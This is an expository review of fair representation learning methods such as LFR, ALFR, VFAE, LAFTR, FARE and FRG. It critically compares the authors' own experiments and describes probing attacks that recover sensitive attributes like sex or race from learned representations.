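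The certificates were looser for classifiers that predicted five medical conditions from Heritage Health representations. For classifiers with measured gaps of at most five points, the certificates ranged from 12 to 57 points. Slack in the certificate does not explain all of this difference. For the condition with the 57-point certificate, FARE and three competing methods all had accuracies of 78.6% or 78.7%, which suggests that their classifiers made the same prediction for almost everyone. Such a classifier has a small gap on any representation, but the certificate also covers vendors' classifiers that use Z more fully.

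### A guarantee with a chosen limit

FARE reports a certificate after training, and the user has to adjust the settings until the certificate is low enough. In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the user choose the limit, ε, and the acceptable chance of exceeding it, δ. Their method, FRG, then returns either an encoder or the message "No Solution Found".

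FRG first sets aside part of the data for a final test. It trains an encoder on the rest to preserve as much information about X as possible while keeping the estimated gap below ε, with a safety margin. It then trains a separate adversary on the finished representations, applies this adversary to the reserved data, and computes a confidence interval for the adversary's parity gap. It releases the encoder only if the whole interval is within ε. If the encoder fails, FRG doesn't try another one on the same reserved data, because with enough attempts an unfair encoder would eventually pass by luck.

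The guarantee requires independent samples from a stable population and enough of them for a t-test. It also requires the best possible adversary, which Luo and colleagues approximate with ordinary training. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in the reserved data, but not for the possibility that a stronger adversary exists. In the LAFTR example, a narrow interval around the small network's 44-point gap would have missed the 69-point gap. Training the adversary only after the encoder is finished should reduce this risk but doesn't remove it. Luo and colleagues also considered limits based on mutual information, which don't depend on an adversary, and found them too loose to be practical.

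FRG was tested on Adult, Heritage Health and a newer income dataset, with training repeated on 20 samples for each limit. On Adult, the limits ranged from 4 to 16 points, with δ set to 10%. On all three datasets, FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of trials, even when the downstream task was to predict S itself, and it returned an encoder at least 90% of the time. Twenty trials are a rather coarse test of a 10% failure rate, because a method that failed 25% of the time would still have about a 9% chance of failing at most twice.

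| Method | How it limits the best attacker | Main assumption beyond a stable population | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair Normalizing Flows | Computes the density of Z in each group | Accurate estimates of the input densities | 22 points on Adult |
| FARE | Counts each group's members in every cell | Independent samples | 39 points on Heritage Health |
| FRG | Tests a trained adversary on reserved data | The trained adversary is the best possible | 4 to 16 points on Adult, as chosen by the user |

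Luo and colleagues report that FARE also kept within the limits in their tests, but that its certificates were often several times larger than the desired limit. They count FRG's smaller numbers as an advantage, but the two sets of numbers are not directly comparable. FARE's limit covers every possible vendor, while FRG's covers only those who can do no better than its adversary. For a regulator who expects vendors to try hard to discriminate, FARE's larger number seems more trustworthy. FRG is more attractive when the main worry is a vendor who wants accuracy and has no interest in recovering S.

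## Comparisons run by the methods' own authors

The proofs do not rank LFR against the adversarial methods, so the ranking has to come from experiments. Researchers introducing new methods ran most of the experiments in this section, usually to show an improvement on earlier work. They know their own method best and have a strong incentive to tune it carefully, so it matters whether they ran LFR at all, how they chose its settings, and whether they measured the parity gap.

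### ALFR against LFR

Edwards and Storkey made the most direct comparison when they introduced ALFR. On the Adult dataset, with sex as S, they trained on 35,000 people and kept about 5,000 each for validation and testing. Their other dataset, Diabetes, has around 100,000 US hospital records, and the task is to predict whether a patient will be readmitted. S is race, which they reduced to whether the patient is Caucasian. They trained on 80,000 records and kept about 10,000 each for validation and testing.

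Each method got 100 training runs with randomly drawn settings. LFR had between 5 and 50 prototypes, while ALFR's encoder had one to three layers of up to 100 units. For both methods, the weight on the fairness term ranged from 0 to 50 and the weight on prediction from 0 to 10. Edwards and Storkey then scored every run on the validation data:

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} - t \times \text{parity gap}$$

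For each value of t from 0 to 3, they picked the run with the highest score and measured it on the test data. At t = 0 only accuracy counts. At t = 1 the score is the one Zemel and colleagues used in 2013, and at t = 3 one point of parity gap lowers the score as much as losing three points of accuracy. Suppose one run has 84% accuracy and a gap of 12 points, and another has 80% accuracy and a gap of 2 points. The first scores higher when t is below 0.4, and the second when t is above 0.4. The curves in their plots move in steps because one run stays the best over a range of t until another overtakes it.

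They repeated all of this on five random splits of the data, using the same splits for both methods. They then computed a 95% confidence interval from the five per-split differences in test score. On average, ALFR scored higher at every t on both datasets. The interval excluded zero for most values of t on Adult and up to about t = 2 on Diabetes.

Edwards and Storkey define the parity gap on yes-or-no decisions, which is the right test of demographic parity. But LFR was not designed for this test, since its parity term controls only average scores.

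### How far the 2015 result goes

With only five differences, the confidence interval extends about 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the mean, so ALFR's advantage must have been fairly consistent to count as significant. However, the five splits came from the same data, and any two of the Adult training sets would share about 77% of their people. The differences are therefore not independent, and the intervals are probably too narrow. The results at different values of t are not independent either, because they often come from the same runs.

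The size of the advantage is also hard to tell because the results appear only in plots. And the score can hide useful models. For example, a third run with 81.5% accuracy and a gap of 7 points would not have the highest score at any t, because a straight line between the two runs above passes through 82% at that gap. Yet a bank that could accept a gap of up to 7 points would want this run. A method with many such models would look worse in this comparison than it is.

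Edwards and Storkey also found LFR sensitive to its settings and starting point. They report that it "could often stick during training", though it gave good results after enough runs. The stuck runs probably lowered LFR's best score only a little. If scores were normally distributed, the best of 100 runs would be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 50 about 2.2, so losing half the runs would reduce the best score by roughly a quarter of a standard deviation. The reduction would be larger if LFR got stuck mainly when the weight on fairness was high, because few usable runs would be left where t is large.

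A bigger limitation is that ALFR changes two parts of LFR. It replaces the prototypes with a neural encoder and the comparison of average weights with an adversary, and its advantage could come from either change. Fifty prototypes describe 35,000 people only crudely, so the encoder alone might explain much of the difference. Training a neural encoder with LFR's parity term would have separated the two explanations, but Edwards and Storkey did not try this.

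They also tested each encoder only with the classifier trained alongside it, not with a new one such as a vendor might build. The experiment is decent evidence that ALFR makes better use of a large dataset than LFR when one organisation trains the whole system, but it provides little evidence about which representation is safer to release.

### A kernel distance in place of an adversary

In the same year, *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) proposed a neural method without an adversary and compared it with LFR. Two of LFR's inventors, Richard Zemel and Kevin Swersky, were on the team, so the team knew the baseline method well.

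Their method, VFAE, builds on the variational autoencoder. For each person, the encoder produces the mean and spread of a normal distribution, and Z is drawn at random from it. As in LAFTR, a decoder then reconstructs X from both Z and S, so Z doesn't need to contain S. A penalty also pulls everyone's distribution towards the same standard distribution, which discourages the encoder from keeping unnecessary information.

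S can still leak into Z when it is correlated with Y, because Z has to help predict Y. Louizos and colleagues therefore added a penalty called the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which measures how far apart two groups of points are:

$$\text{MMD} = \underset{\text{within group 0}}{\text{avg}} k(z,z') + \underset{\text{within group 1}}{\text{avg}} k(z,z') - 2\,\underset{\text{between groups}}{\text{avg}} k(z,z')$$

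Louizos and colleagues measured the similarity of two points with the kernel k(z, z′) = exp(−c‖z − z′‖²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With this kernel and unlimited data, the MMD is zero only if the two groups have the same distribution.

The MMD can detect the problem in the two-prototype example, where LFR's parity term is zero. Suppose Z is the weight on one prototype, which is 0.5 for everyone in group A, 0 for half of group B and 1 for the other half. With c = 1, the average similarity is 1 within group A, 0.684 within group B and 0.779 between the groups, so the MMD is 1 + 0.684 − 1.558 = 0.126. Louizos and colleagues use almost the same example to criticise LFR.

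The MMD is a fixed formula, which avoids the instability of adversarial training, but the user has to choose c. With c = 0.01, the MMD in the example is only 0.00002, so the penalty would have almost no effect. Edwards and Storkey knew of this work and wrote that it was not yet clear when MMD would be preferable to an adversary.

Louizos and colleagues used the same three datasets and splits as the 2013 LFR experiments, and wrote their own implementation of LFR with 50 prototypes. Besides accuracy and the parity gap, they measured how well a logistic regression and a random forest could predict S from each representation. A random forest combines many decision trees and can find more complicated patterns than a logistic regression.

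On Adult, LFR had the highest accuracy and the lowest parity gap of all the methods. But the random forest could still predict S from LFR's representation, and Louizos and colleagues judged that VFAE was best at removing S while keeping most of the information about Y. These results are compatible because the parity gap was measured with a logistic regression, which equal average weights constrain much more than they constrain a random forest. A random forest can also use the spread of the weights and the way they combine.

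The other two datasets are less informative. On German credit, neither classifier could predict S from any of the representations, but LFR had a larger parity gap than VFAE. With only 1,000 people in the dataset, that difference might be due to chance. On Heritage Health, only 15% of patients spent any days in hospital, and every model seemed to predict "no days" for everyone, which leaves no parity gap to compare.

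The better method on Adult therefore depends on how Z will be used. A lender who only wants to fit a linear model to Z would do better with LFR, while a regulator who doesn't know what vendors will do with Z would prefer VFAE. The comparison also makes the ALFR result look like weaker evidence that LFR is generally worse, because a competent implementation of LFR could beat at least one neural method on both accuracy and parity, even though that method had a more flexible encoder and a more sensitive penalty.

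### Which attribute did they hide?

Louizos and colleagues write that S was age on Adult and gender on German credit, but the 2013 experiments used sex on Adult and age on German credit. They probably swapped the two in their description, since they used the 2013 splits and the caption of their plot of the Adult representations identifies the points as men and women.

*Controllable Invariance through Adversarial Feature Learning* (Xie, Dai and colleagues, 2017) gives the same description and follows the data preparation of both earlier papers. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018) noticed the discrepancy and explained in a footnote to *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* that they used gender for Adult, as in 2013. Their figures support this, since always guessing the larger group was right 67.5% of the time, about the share of men in Adult. For German credit, they used age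 as S.

Later papers also describe the Adult label differently. It records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, but Louizos and colleagues describe it as having more than $50,000 in an account, Xie and colleagues as savings, and Moyer and colleagues as money saved in the bank. These look like errors of description rather than different experiments. Still, a reader who took the text literally would conclude that LFR's good result on Adult came from hiding age.

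Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, hid gender on both Adult and German credit, so their German results are not comparable with those from 2013. The name "Health" refers to two different tasks. In the LFR and VFAE experiments, the label is whether a patient will spend any days in hospital. For LAFTR, Madras and colleagues used the same data source but predicted the Charlson index, which estimates a patient's risk of death from their other illnesses, and divided patients at age 70 instead of 65.

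### Accuracy without a parity gap

Xie and colleagues proposed a method that is close to ALFR but uses a gradient reversal layer, gives S to the encoder and has no decoder. They report the following accuracies for predicting Y.

| Method | Adult | German credit |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues' adversarial method | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| LFR | 82.3% | 72.3% |
| VFAE | 81.3% | 72.7% |

The adversarial method is the most accurate on both datasets, and LFR again beats VFAE on Adult. However, Xie and colleagues don't say whether they ran LFR and VFAE themselves or took the numbers from earlier work. The differences on German credit are also close to what chance could produce, since each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.4 points even if the test folds covered all 1,000 people.

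More seriously, they did not report the parity gap. A model can be more accurate because it is less fair, so these accuracies cannot show which method has the better trade-off. Their evidence for fairness is that a logistic regression could not predict S from any of the three representations much better than by guessing the larger group. But a logistic regression can miss a lot of the information about S that remains in a representation, as the random forest had already shown for LFR.

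They also measured accuracy on what they call biased categories, meaning the smaller group among people with each label. Their method reached 78.8% on Adult, compared with 74.8% for a model without a fairness term. This was meant to test whether a model correctly classifies people who defy a stereotype. But if the sensitive attribute S was sex, women were the smaller group among both high and low earners, so the measure was the average of accuracy on high-earning women and accuracy on low-earning women. That is useful to know, but a model can score well on it and still select men far more often.

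Moyer and colleagues tested the representations more severely, by training a new network with three hidden layers to predict S from Z after each encoder had been trained. They reran VFAE and the method of Xie and colleagues to compare them with their own method, but did not run LFR. Their method penalises an upper bound on the mutual information between Z and S instead of using an adversary. In practice, this means compressing Z while giving the decoder S.

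| Method, on Adult | Accuracy on income | Accuracy of new network on sex | Smallest gap consistent with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the larger class | 75.2% | 67.5% | 0 points |
| VFAE | 84.2% | 88.2% | 64 points |
| Xie and colleagues' method | 83.1% | 88.8% | 66 points |
| Moyer and colleagues' method | 84.2% | 77.6% | 31 points |

The last column follows from the others. If 67.5% of people are men and a network is right about 88.8% of everyone, it must be right about at least 66% of the women, even if it identifies every man correctly. In that case, a vendor who accepted everyone the network classified as a man would accept all the men and 34% of the women, a gap of 66 points. Any other division of the network's mistakes between men and women makes the gap larger. A vendor could therefore discriminate seriously using any of the three representations, although Moyer and colleagues'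 allows the least discrimination. On German credit, Moyer and colleagues found the three methods roughly equivalent.

Moyer and colleagues could not reproduce the good results that Xie and colleagues reported for hiding S. The adversary inside the model predicted S poorly, as intended, but a new adversary could easily predict S from the same representation. They attribute this to the encoder and adversary getting stuck in a poor solution. They acknowledge that they may have built a stronger adversary than Xie and colleagues did. This seems quite likely, since they could reproduce the figures that Louizos and colleagues had obtained with logistic regression.

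Their experience also shows the risk of relying on a competitor's implementation of a method. In an earlier version of their paper, the representations from Xie and colleagues' method looked badly distorted. They later found that training had not converged, and the method did slightly better once they fixed this.

### LFR with borrowed settings

Feng and colleagues ran LFR on four datasets, with gender as the sensitive attribute S. Two were Adult and German credit. The other two, Fraud and Investor, came from PPDai, a Chinese lending platform. Fraud has 205,835 users, labelled by whether they seriously defaulted, and Investor has 9,827 users, labelled by whether they invested more than $73,000.

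Their own method is adversarial. The adversary, which they call a critic, estimates the earthmover distance between the groups' representations instead of classifying people. Dwork and colleagues had used the same kind of distance in their theory. The critic gives each representation a number and is trained to make the groups' average numbers as different as possible. A limit on how steeply its output can change keeps it from inflating the difference. The encoder learns to shrink the difference while still allowing a decoder to reconstruct X.

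They report that their method was fairer than LFR on all four datasets, kept more of the original information and classified better. They also say LFR was not competitive even on Fraud and Investor, where ordinary representations were already fairly balanced. LFR did much worse here than in the comparison by Louizos and colleagues, and there are reasons to doubt this result.

Feng and colleagues used the settings LFR's inventors had suggested, apparently without tuning them for each dataset. The inventors had never seen the PPDai data, and they had used validation data to choose their own settings for each dataset. The reconstruction errors also look suspicious.

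| Mean squared reconstruction error | Adult | German credit | Fraud | Investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary autoencoder | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Feng and colleagues' method | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| LFR | 1.12 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.10 |

If each feature was scaled to have a variance of 1, replacing everyone with the average person would give an error of about 1, and LFR's reconstructions would be no better on three of the four datasets. In 2013, Zemel and colleagues had fixed the weight on reconstruction at 0.01. Copying that setting would produce a version of LFR that puts very little weight on preserving X, so a comparison of how well the two methods preserve X would mostly reflect the setting.

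The fairness results have a different weakness, in that they mostly test whether the representation has the equal averages it was trained to have. In the main experiments, Feng and colleagues used a linear critic, which, like LFR's parity term, could detect only differences between the groups' averages. They then measured parity as the ratio between the groups' average scores, not their selection rates. The results are therefore a reasonable check on mean demographic parity, but not on equal selection rates.

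They also tried ALFR and LAFTR but left out the detailed results because the methods were unstable. In their runs on Adult, the adversary could not predict sex by the end of training, but a new classifier with the same architecture usually could, which matches what Moyer and colleagues found. Without numbers, readers cannot tell whether ALFR or LAFTR still did better than LFR.

### LAFTR's tests

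Madras and colleagues did not run LFR, although two of its inventors, Zemel and Toniann Pitassi, helped develop LAFTR. On Adult, with gender as S, they compared LAFTR's group-averaged loss with ALFR's cross-entropy. They trained encoders with a range of fairness weights, froze each one, and trained a new classifier on its output without any fairness term. This test is closer to a vendor's situation than Edwards and Storkey's test. It also changes only the loss, which makes the cause of any difference clearer.

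LAFTR's loss gave the highest accuracy when the parity gap was small. This fits the earlier calculation that cross-entropy puts very little pressure on the encoder to remove the last few points of a gap. At larger gaps the results were uneven, which Madras and colleagues attribute to unstable training. They took the median of seven runs at each fairness weight and drew the trade-off curve through the best of these medians. Keeping only the best points can make an erratic method look better than it is, because its unlucky results are left out. But they treated both losses the same way, and taking medians should reduce this bias.

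Their other experiment tested whether a representation stays fair when a vendor uses it for a new task. They trained encoders on Heritage Health, with age as S and the Charlson index as the original label. They then froze the encoders and trained new classifiers to predict whether patients had made insurance claims for each of ten common medical conditions. LAFTR's encoder learned to reconstruct X as well as to hide S, because otherwise adversarial training would remove anything that did not help with the original task.

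The comparison measured fairness by equalized odds, not demographic parity. The measure adds the groups' difference in false positive rates to their difference in false negative rates, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. The averages in the table are calculated from the results for the ten tasks.

| What the new classifier used | Average equalized-odds difference | Tasks on which it was fairest |
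|---|---|---|
| Original features | 0.261 | 0 |
| Hidden layer of an ordinary network | 0.244 | 1 |
| Hidden layer of a network with a fairness penalty | 0.232 | 1 |
| Hidden layer of a network with an output-only adversary | 0.249 | 1 |
| LAFTR | 0.158 | 7 |

Madras and colleagues reported that LAFTR improved on the original features by about 20% on average, but their results for the separate tasks average about 40%. LAFTR lost only marginally more accuracy than the other transferred representations. It was close behind on the three tasks where it wasn't the fairest, while each of the others was much less fair on several tasks.

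The output-only adversary did no better than an ordinary network here. This is good evidence for the theoretical point that such an adversary makes one set of predictions fair but leaves S in the hidden layers. A network with a fairness penalty on its predictions had the same problem. For a regulator who wants to release a representation, the experiment strongly supports letting the adversary see Z. It doesn't show that LAFTR is better than LFR, which also acts on the representation and might have done well.

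### An equalized-odds result that is also informative about parity

Zhang and colleagues did not run LFR either. They trained a logistic regression on Adult, with sex as S and an output-only adversary targeting equalized odds. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The final false positive rate was 6.5% for women and 7.0% for men, and the final false negative rate was 44.6% for women and 43.5% for men. Neither difference was statistically significant.

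They do not report the parity gap, but it can be worked out from the numbers of people in each category.

| | Women selected | Men selected | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 445 of 5,421 (8.2%) | 2,759 of 10,860 (25.4%) | 17.2 points |
| With the adversary | 640 of 5,421 (11.8%) | 2,373 of 10,860 (21.9%) | 10.0 points |

Equal error rates leave a parity gap when base rates differ, so a gap of 10 points does not mean the method failed. In this test set, 30.0% of men and 10.9% of women had high incomes, and the true positive rate was about 49 points above the false positive rate. Multiplying the 19.1-point difference in base rates by 0.49 gives an expected gap of about 9.4 points, close to the actual one. The result is not directly comparable with LFR's parity results on Adult, because this method aims for equal error rates and LFR aims for parity.

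Zhang and colleagues compared their error rates with those reported by Beutel and colleagues and found theirs more equal between the sexes. Before any attempt to remove bias, however, the false negative rate for women was 6.5% in Beutel and colleagues' model and 44.9% in Zhang and colleagues' model. These starting points are hard to reconcile, so the comparison is not very informative about the two methods.

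### LAFTR as the baseline

Researchers proposing later methods have often compared them with LAFTR instead of LFR. Balunović and colleagues did so for Fair Normalizing Flows in 2021, and *Learning fair representation with a parametric integral probability metric* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses LAFTR as its main comparison. That paper uses "LFR" as an abbreviation for the whole field of learning fair representations, and its experiments do not include the 2013 method of that name. Kim, Kim and colleagues reran LAFTR themselves and averaged the results of five runs.

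They replaced the usual adversary with a single unit that computes σ(θ·z + μ). Training chooses θ and μ to make the groups' average outputs as different as possible. LAFTR's adversary also maximises this difference, so the method is close to LAFTR with the smallest possible adversary. Even a single unit can detect differences between groups. In the two-prototype example, a steep σ that switches from 0 to 1 at z = 0.25 gives an output of about 1 for everyone in group A but only half of group B, so the averages differ by about 0.5. Kim and colleagues proved that if no unit of this form can find a difference, the two groups have the same distribution.

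The Heritage Health comparison used encoders trained without any labels to predict five of the conditions from the LAFTR experiment. On average, a representation without a fairness term gave an accuracy of 70.4% and a parity gap of 11.6 points. LAFTR gave 69.0% and 8.4 points, and the simpler adversary gave 69.1% and 6.3 points. LAFTR did particularly badly on one condition, where it lost 2.3 points of accuracy and reduced the gap only from 11.0 to 10.3 points.

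The simpler adversary also had a smaller gap than LAFTR on two newer datasets. On ACSIncome, a replacement for Adult, the gap was 13.5 points without a fairness term, 2.7 with LAFTR and 1.7 with the simpler adversary. The two adversarial methods had almost the same accuracy. On Toxicity, which contains ratings of Wikipedia comments, the gaps were 4.2, 2.1 and 1.3 points, in the same order.

Part of the advantage may come from easier training. When Kim and colleagues trained LAFTR on Adult with Adam, the optimiser Edwards and Storkey also used, its trade-off curve changed a lot with the learning rate, and many fairness weights led to poor solutions. Kim and colleagues' own method gave much steadier results. This suggests that a larger adversary isn't always better in practice, even though the strongest possible one is best in theory, because training may not find the parameters that would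 let it detect more.

By 2025, inventors were also comparing certified methods with each other, as Luo and colleagues did with FRG and FARE.

### Who compared what

Only three of these papers, by Edwards and Storkey, Xie and colleagues, and Feng and colleagues, report results comparing LFR with an adversarial method. The adversarial method did better in all three, and its inventors ran each comparison. LFR did best when two of its own inventors were involved, and LAFTR did worse when Kim and colleagues tested it than when Madras and colleagues did. Some of this may reflect real progress, but careful tuning probably explains part of it. Edwards and Storkey's experiment deserves the most weight of the three because they gave both methods the same number of runs and measured accuracy and parity together.

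| Comparison | Did it run LFR? | Data and sensitive attribute | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Storkey, 2015 | Yes, 100 settings per split | Adult (sex), Diabetes (race) | ALFR, at every trade-off between accuracy and parity gap |
| Louizos and colleagues, 2015 | Yes, own implementation | Adult (probably sex), German credit (probably age), Health (age) | On Adult, LFR for accuracy and parity gap, VFAE for hiding S |
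| Xie and colleagues, 2017 | Unclear; gives results for it | Adult (probably sex), German credit (probably age), Health (age) | Their adversarial method for accuracy on Adult and German credit; no parity gap |
| Madras and colleagues, 2018 | No | Adult (sex) | LAFTR's loss over ALFR's when the gap is small |
| Madras and colleagues, 2018, new tasks | No | Health (age) | LAFTR on 7 of 10 tasks, for equalized odds |
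| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | No | Adult (sex) | Their output-only adversary, for equalized odds, against published figures |
| Moyer and colleagues, 2018 | No | Adult (sex), German credit (age) | Their method without an adversary, for hiding S on Adult |
| Feng and colleagues, 2019 | Yes, with suggested settings | Adult, German credit, Fraud, Investor (all sex) | Their adversarial method over LFR; no figures for ALFR or LAFTR |
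| Kim and colleagues, 2022 | No | Adult (sex), COMPAS (race), Health (age), ACSIncome, Toxicity | Their simpler adversary over LAFTR |

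## Attempts to recover the sensitive attribute

Moyer et al. and Feng et al. both found that a new network could predict S from representations even when the adversary used in training could not. Others have since repeated this kind of attack on text, biological data and the usual fairness datasets. Their results matter most to a regulator who wants to share Z, since they show what a vendor could learn from it.

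### How the test works

After training the encoder, the tester freezes it and trains a new classifier, called a probe, to predict S from Z. The tester then measures the probe's accuracy on people who were not in its training data. If the probe does clearly better than guessing, Z still contains information about S.

Always guessing the larger group scores 50% on balanced accuracy, but about 67% on plain accuracy on Adult. Some researchers use the AUC, the chance that the probe gives a random member of group 1 a higher score than a random member of group 0, which is 0.5 for guessing. Another possible baseline is the score of the same probe trained on shuffled S labels. It also helps to train a second probe to predict Y, as *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) does, because an encoder that destroyed all information would also prevent the first probe from recovering S.

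If a probe or any other attacker recovers S with balanced accuracy BA, a classifier using the same representation can have a parity gap of 2BA − 1. A probe trained for plain accuracy may ignore a small group and miss a gap. Luo and colleagues avoid this by looking for the classifier whose decisions have the largest covariance with S, since the parity gap equals that covariance divided by the variance of S.

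A probe that scores 50% is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that that probe failed to recover the attribute. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (2026), which probes language-model representations for patients' recorded race, warns that the result depends on the probe's capacity and does not guarantee safety against stronger attackers.

The adversary's accuracy at the end of training is even weaker evidence. A probe can be trained on a fixed encoder until it stops improving, whereas the adversary is trained against an encoder that keeps changing to make it fail. In the earlier example, two networks circle the solution, with group 1 at Z = d/2 and group 0 at −d/2. If the encoder has just moved group 1 from slightly above zero to slightly below it, and group 0 the other way, the adversary still classifies points above zero as group 1. Its accuracy is then 0%, although a new probe would quickly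 reach 100%.

### Attacks on text

Text is a hard case because word choice and spelling reveal a lot about a writer. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on Twitter messages for two tasks: predicting whether a message had contained positive or negative emojis, and predicting whether it had mentioned another user. They used a gradient reversal layer to train the networks to hide the writer's race, gender or age from an adversary with one hidden layer. The race labels came from a model that used the writer's location and words, so they partly reflect dialect. Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that guessing would be right half the time and S would be independent of Y.

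In the experiment on emojis and race, the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. A new attacker with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same messages, reached 56.0%. With 10,000 test messages, the standard error is half a point, so chance cannot explain the difference. On messages not used in the adversarial training, the attacker reached 59.7%.

| Task and attribute | New attacker, no adversary in training | New attacker, after adversarial training | Parity gap this makes possible |
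|---|---|---|---|
| Emojis, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12 points |
| Mentions, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26 points |
| Mentions, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17 points |
| Mentions, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 15 points |

Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing in the first row, but only about a sixth in the third. The adversary's own accuracy was around 50% in every case.

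Elazar and Goldberg then tried adversaries with up to 8,000 hidden units, larger weights on the adversary's loss, and several adversaries at once. In the emoji task, five adversaries reduced the attacker's accuracy at predicting race from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the network could not learn the main task. No setting worked best in all cases. They also made a version of the data in which each kind of message came mostly from one race. On this data, the attacker reached 60.6% after training with the standard adversary and up to 69.4% after training with larger ones. This fits the later finding by Kim and colleagues that a larger adversary is not always better in practice.

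Attackers tested on part of the encoder's own training data still reached between 58.1% and 64.3%, so the encoder had not hidden S even for the messages it trained on. A failure to generalize to new messages therefore does not explain the attackers' success.

### Do the attacks work on new people?

Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019) that some of these results were less general than they appeared. The gender and age data came from only 436 users, with up to 1,000 messages each, so an attacker could do well by learning the habits of particular people. After adversarial training, the attackers' accuracy on unseen users from the same collection was 53.7% for gender and 53.5% for age. On messages from other sources, the same attackers' accuracy was mostly close to 50%, although it reached 55.1% for age on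 blogs.

Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had relied on patterns specific to one sample. That is a good reason to test probes on new people, preferably from the population where a vendor will use the representation. However, they did not retest race, the strongest case, and they applied the old attackers to the new sources without training new ones there. A vendor who knew the gender of some of its own customers could train a probe on them, so the failure of an old probe does not show that the representation is safe. Barrett and colleagues themselves say their results do not undermine Elazar and Goldberg's main point that adversarial training does not always remove the attribute.

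### Attacks on gene-expression data

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity. They mainly wanted predictions to carry over to new studies, so the network had to hide each sample's tissue, sequencing platform and study of origin from an adversary, as well as the animal's sex. They gave the adversary considerable advantages, with hidden layers of 256 and 128 units and five updates for every two that trained the encoder against it.

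The adversary's loss rose and then levelled off, as expected if the encoder is hiding the sensitive attributes. Yet a logistic regression trained afterwards on the representation still recovered considerable information about them, compared with a shuffled-label baseline. Its accuracy mostly fell as the adversary's weight increased, but not steadily.

Paul and colleagues suggest that the adversary may have had too little capacity, and that the attributes may have been related to age. The relation to age would explain why the encoder kept the information, but not why the adversary failed to detect it. Too little capacity also seems an unlikely explanation, because a network with hidden layers can approximate any logistic regression. More probably, the adversary could have represented the right rule but didn't learn it while the encoder kept changing.

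### Eight methods on six datasets

The broadest test is *10 Years of Fair Representations*, in which Cerrato and colleagues compared LFR, an adversarial classifier with gradient reversal, and six other methods. They tested the methods on Adult, German credit, COMPAS, a bank marketing dataset, and census income data from Alaska and Hawaii. They chose the two states because flexible models predicted race there much better than linear ones did, which should make race harder to hide.

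For each method and dataset, they split the data at random 15 times. On each split they tried 100 combinations of settings and kept the one that best predicted Y. They then retrained the model with 11 different weights on fairness by minimising

$$(1-\gamma)\,L_{\text{class}} + \gamma\,L_{\text{fair}}$$

where γ runs from 0, which ignores fairness, to 1, which ignores Y. Finally, they froze each encoder and used AutoML, software that tries out different kinds of model and settings automatically, to look for the best probe for S. The whole study took about 225,000 model fits and another 110,000 fits by AutoML. The design implies 7,920 frozen encoders, so the software probably tried about 14 models on each.

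The measure of fairness for decisions was the parity gap averaged over 100 evenly spaced cut-offs, so a method could not do well just because its gap was small at one cut-off. Most methods offered about the same trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and decisions became fairer as γ rose. The main exception was the adversarial classifier on COMPAS, which did better than all the others, although mostly at high values of γ. By this measure, there is little reason to prefer either LFR or adversarial training for making a single decision.

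The probes separated the methods much more clearly.

| Method | How it tries to hide S | Form of Z | Probe for S at high γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFR | Equal average prototype weights | Exact | Often well above chance |
| Adversarial classifier | Gradient reversal | Exact | Often well above chance |
| Deep Domain Confusion | MMD penalty | Exact | Often well above chance |
| NVP | Moves S into one number, then sets it to zero | Exact | Often well above chance |
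| VFAE | MMD penalty | Random | Close to chance |
| ICVAE (Moyer and colleagues' method) | Penalty on mutual information | Random | Close to chance |
| BinaryMI | Penalty on mutual information | Random and rounded | Close to chance |
| DetBinaryMI | Penalty on mutual information | Rounded | Close to chance |

"Exact" here means that the encoder gives the same person the same finely graded numbers every time. BinaryMI uses units that switch on or off at random, and DetBinaryMI replaces the random draws with rounding. Recovery of the sensitive attribute was also close to chance with DetBinaryMI, so randomness does not seem essential. Deep Domain Confusion and VFAE both penalise the MMD, but only VFAE draws Z at random, which suggests that the form of Z matters at least as much as the penalty. The two methods also differ in other ways, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of Z's form.

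The result for LFR agrees with a 2015 finding that a random forest could recover S from LFR's representation. This result applies to the version of LFR in the AIF360 software library, which is deterministic and returns continuous numbers. Cerrato and colleagues note that the 2013 formulation appears to be discrete and random. The experiment therefore did not test releasing one randomly drawn prototype per person, which remains a promising option.

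The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the adversarial classifier. Cerrato and colleagues chose each model's settings with γ at zero, so the adversary had no influence on the encoder. Adversarial training depends heavily on the balance between its networks, so settings that predict Y well without an adversary may hide S poorly with one. Careful tuning might have lowered the probe's scores, but Elazar and Goldberg varied the size, weight and number of adversaries and could not stop the leakage.

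### Fair decisions from a representation that reveals S

Cerrato and colleagues distinguish fair allocation from invariant representation. Fair allocation concerns decisions, and in their experiments it means a small parity gap. A representation is invariant if it is independent of the sensitive attribute S. Invariance guarantees fair allocation, but a model can allocate fairly without it.

Their explanation is that a weak classifier can look fair. In the equalized-odds example from the first section, a classifier with true and false positive rates of 80% and 20% had a parity gap of 18 points. With the same base rates, a classifier with rates of 60% and 40% would have a gap of only 6 points, because its decisions would be closer to random. Both classifiers could use the same Z, so a vendor who replaced the weaker one with the better one would triple the gap without learning anything new about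 S.

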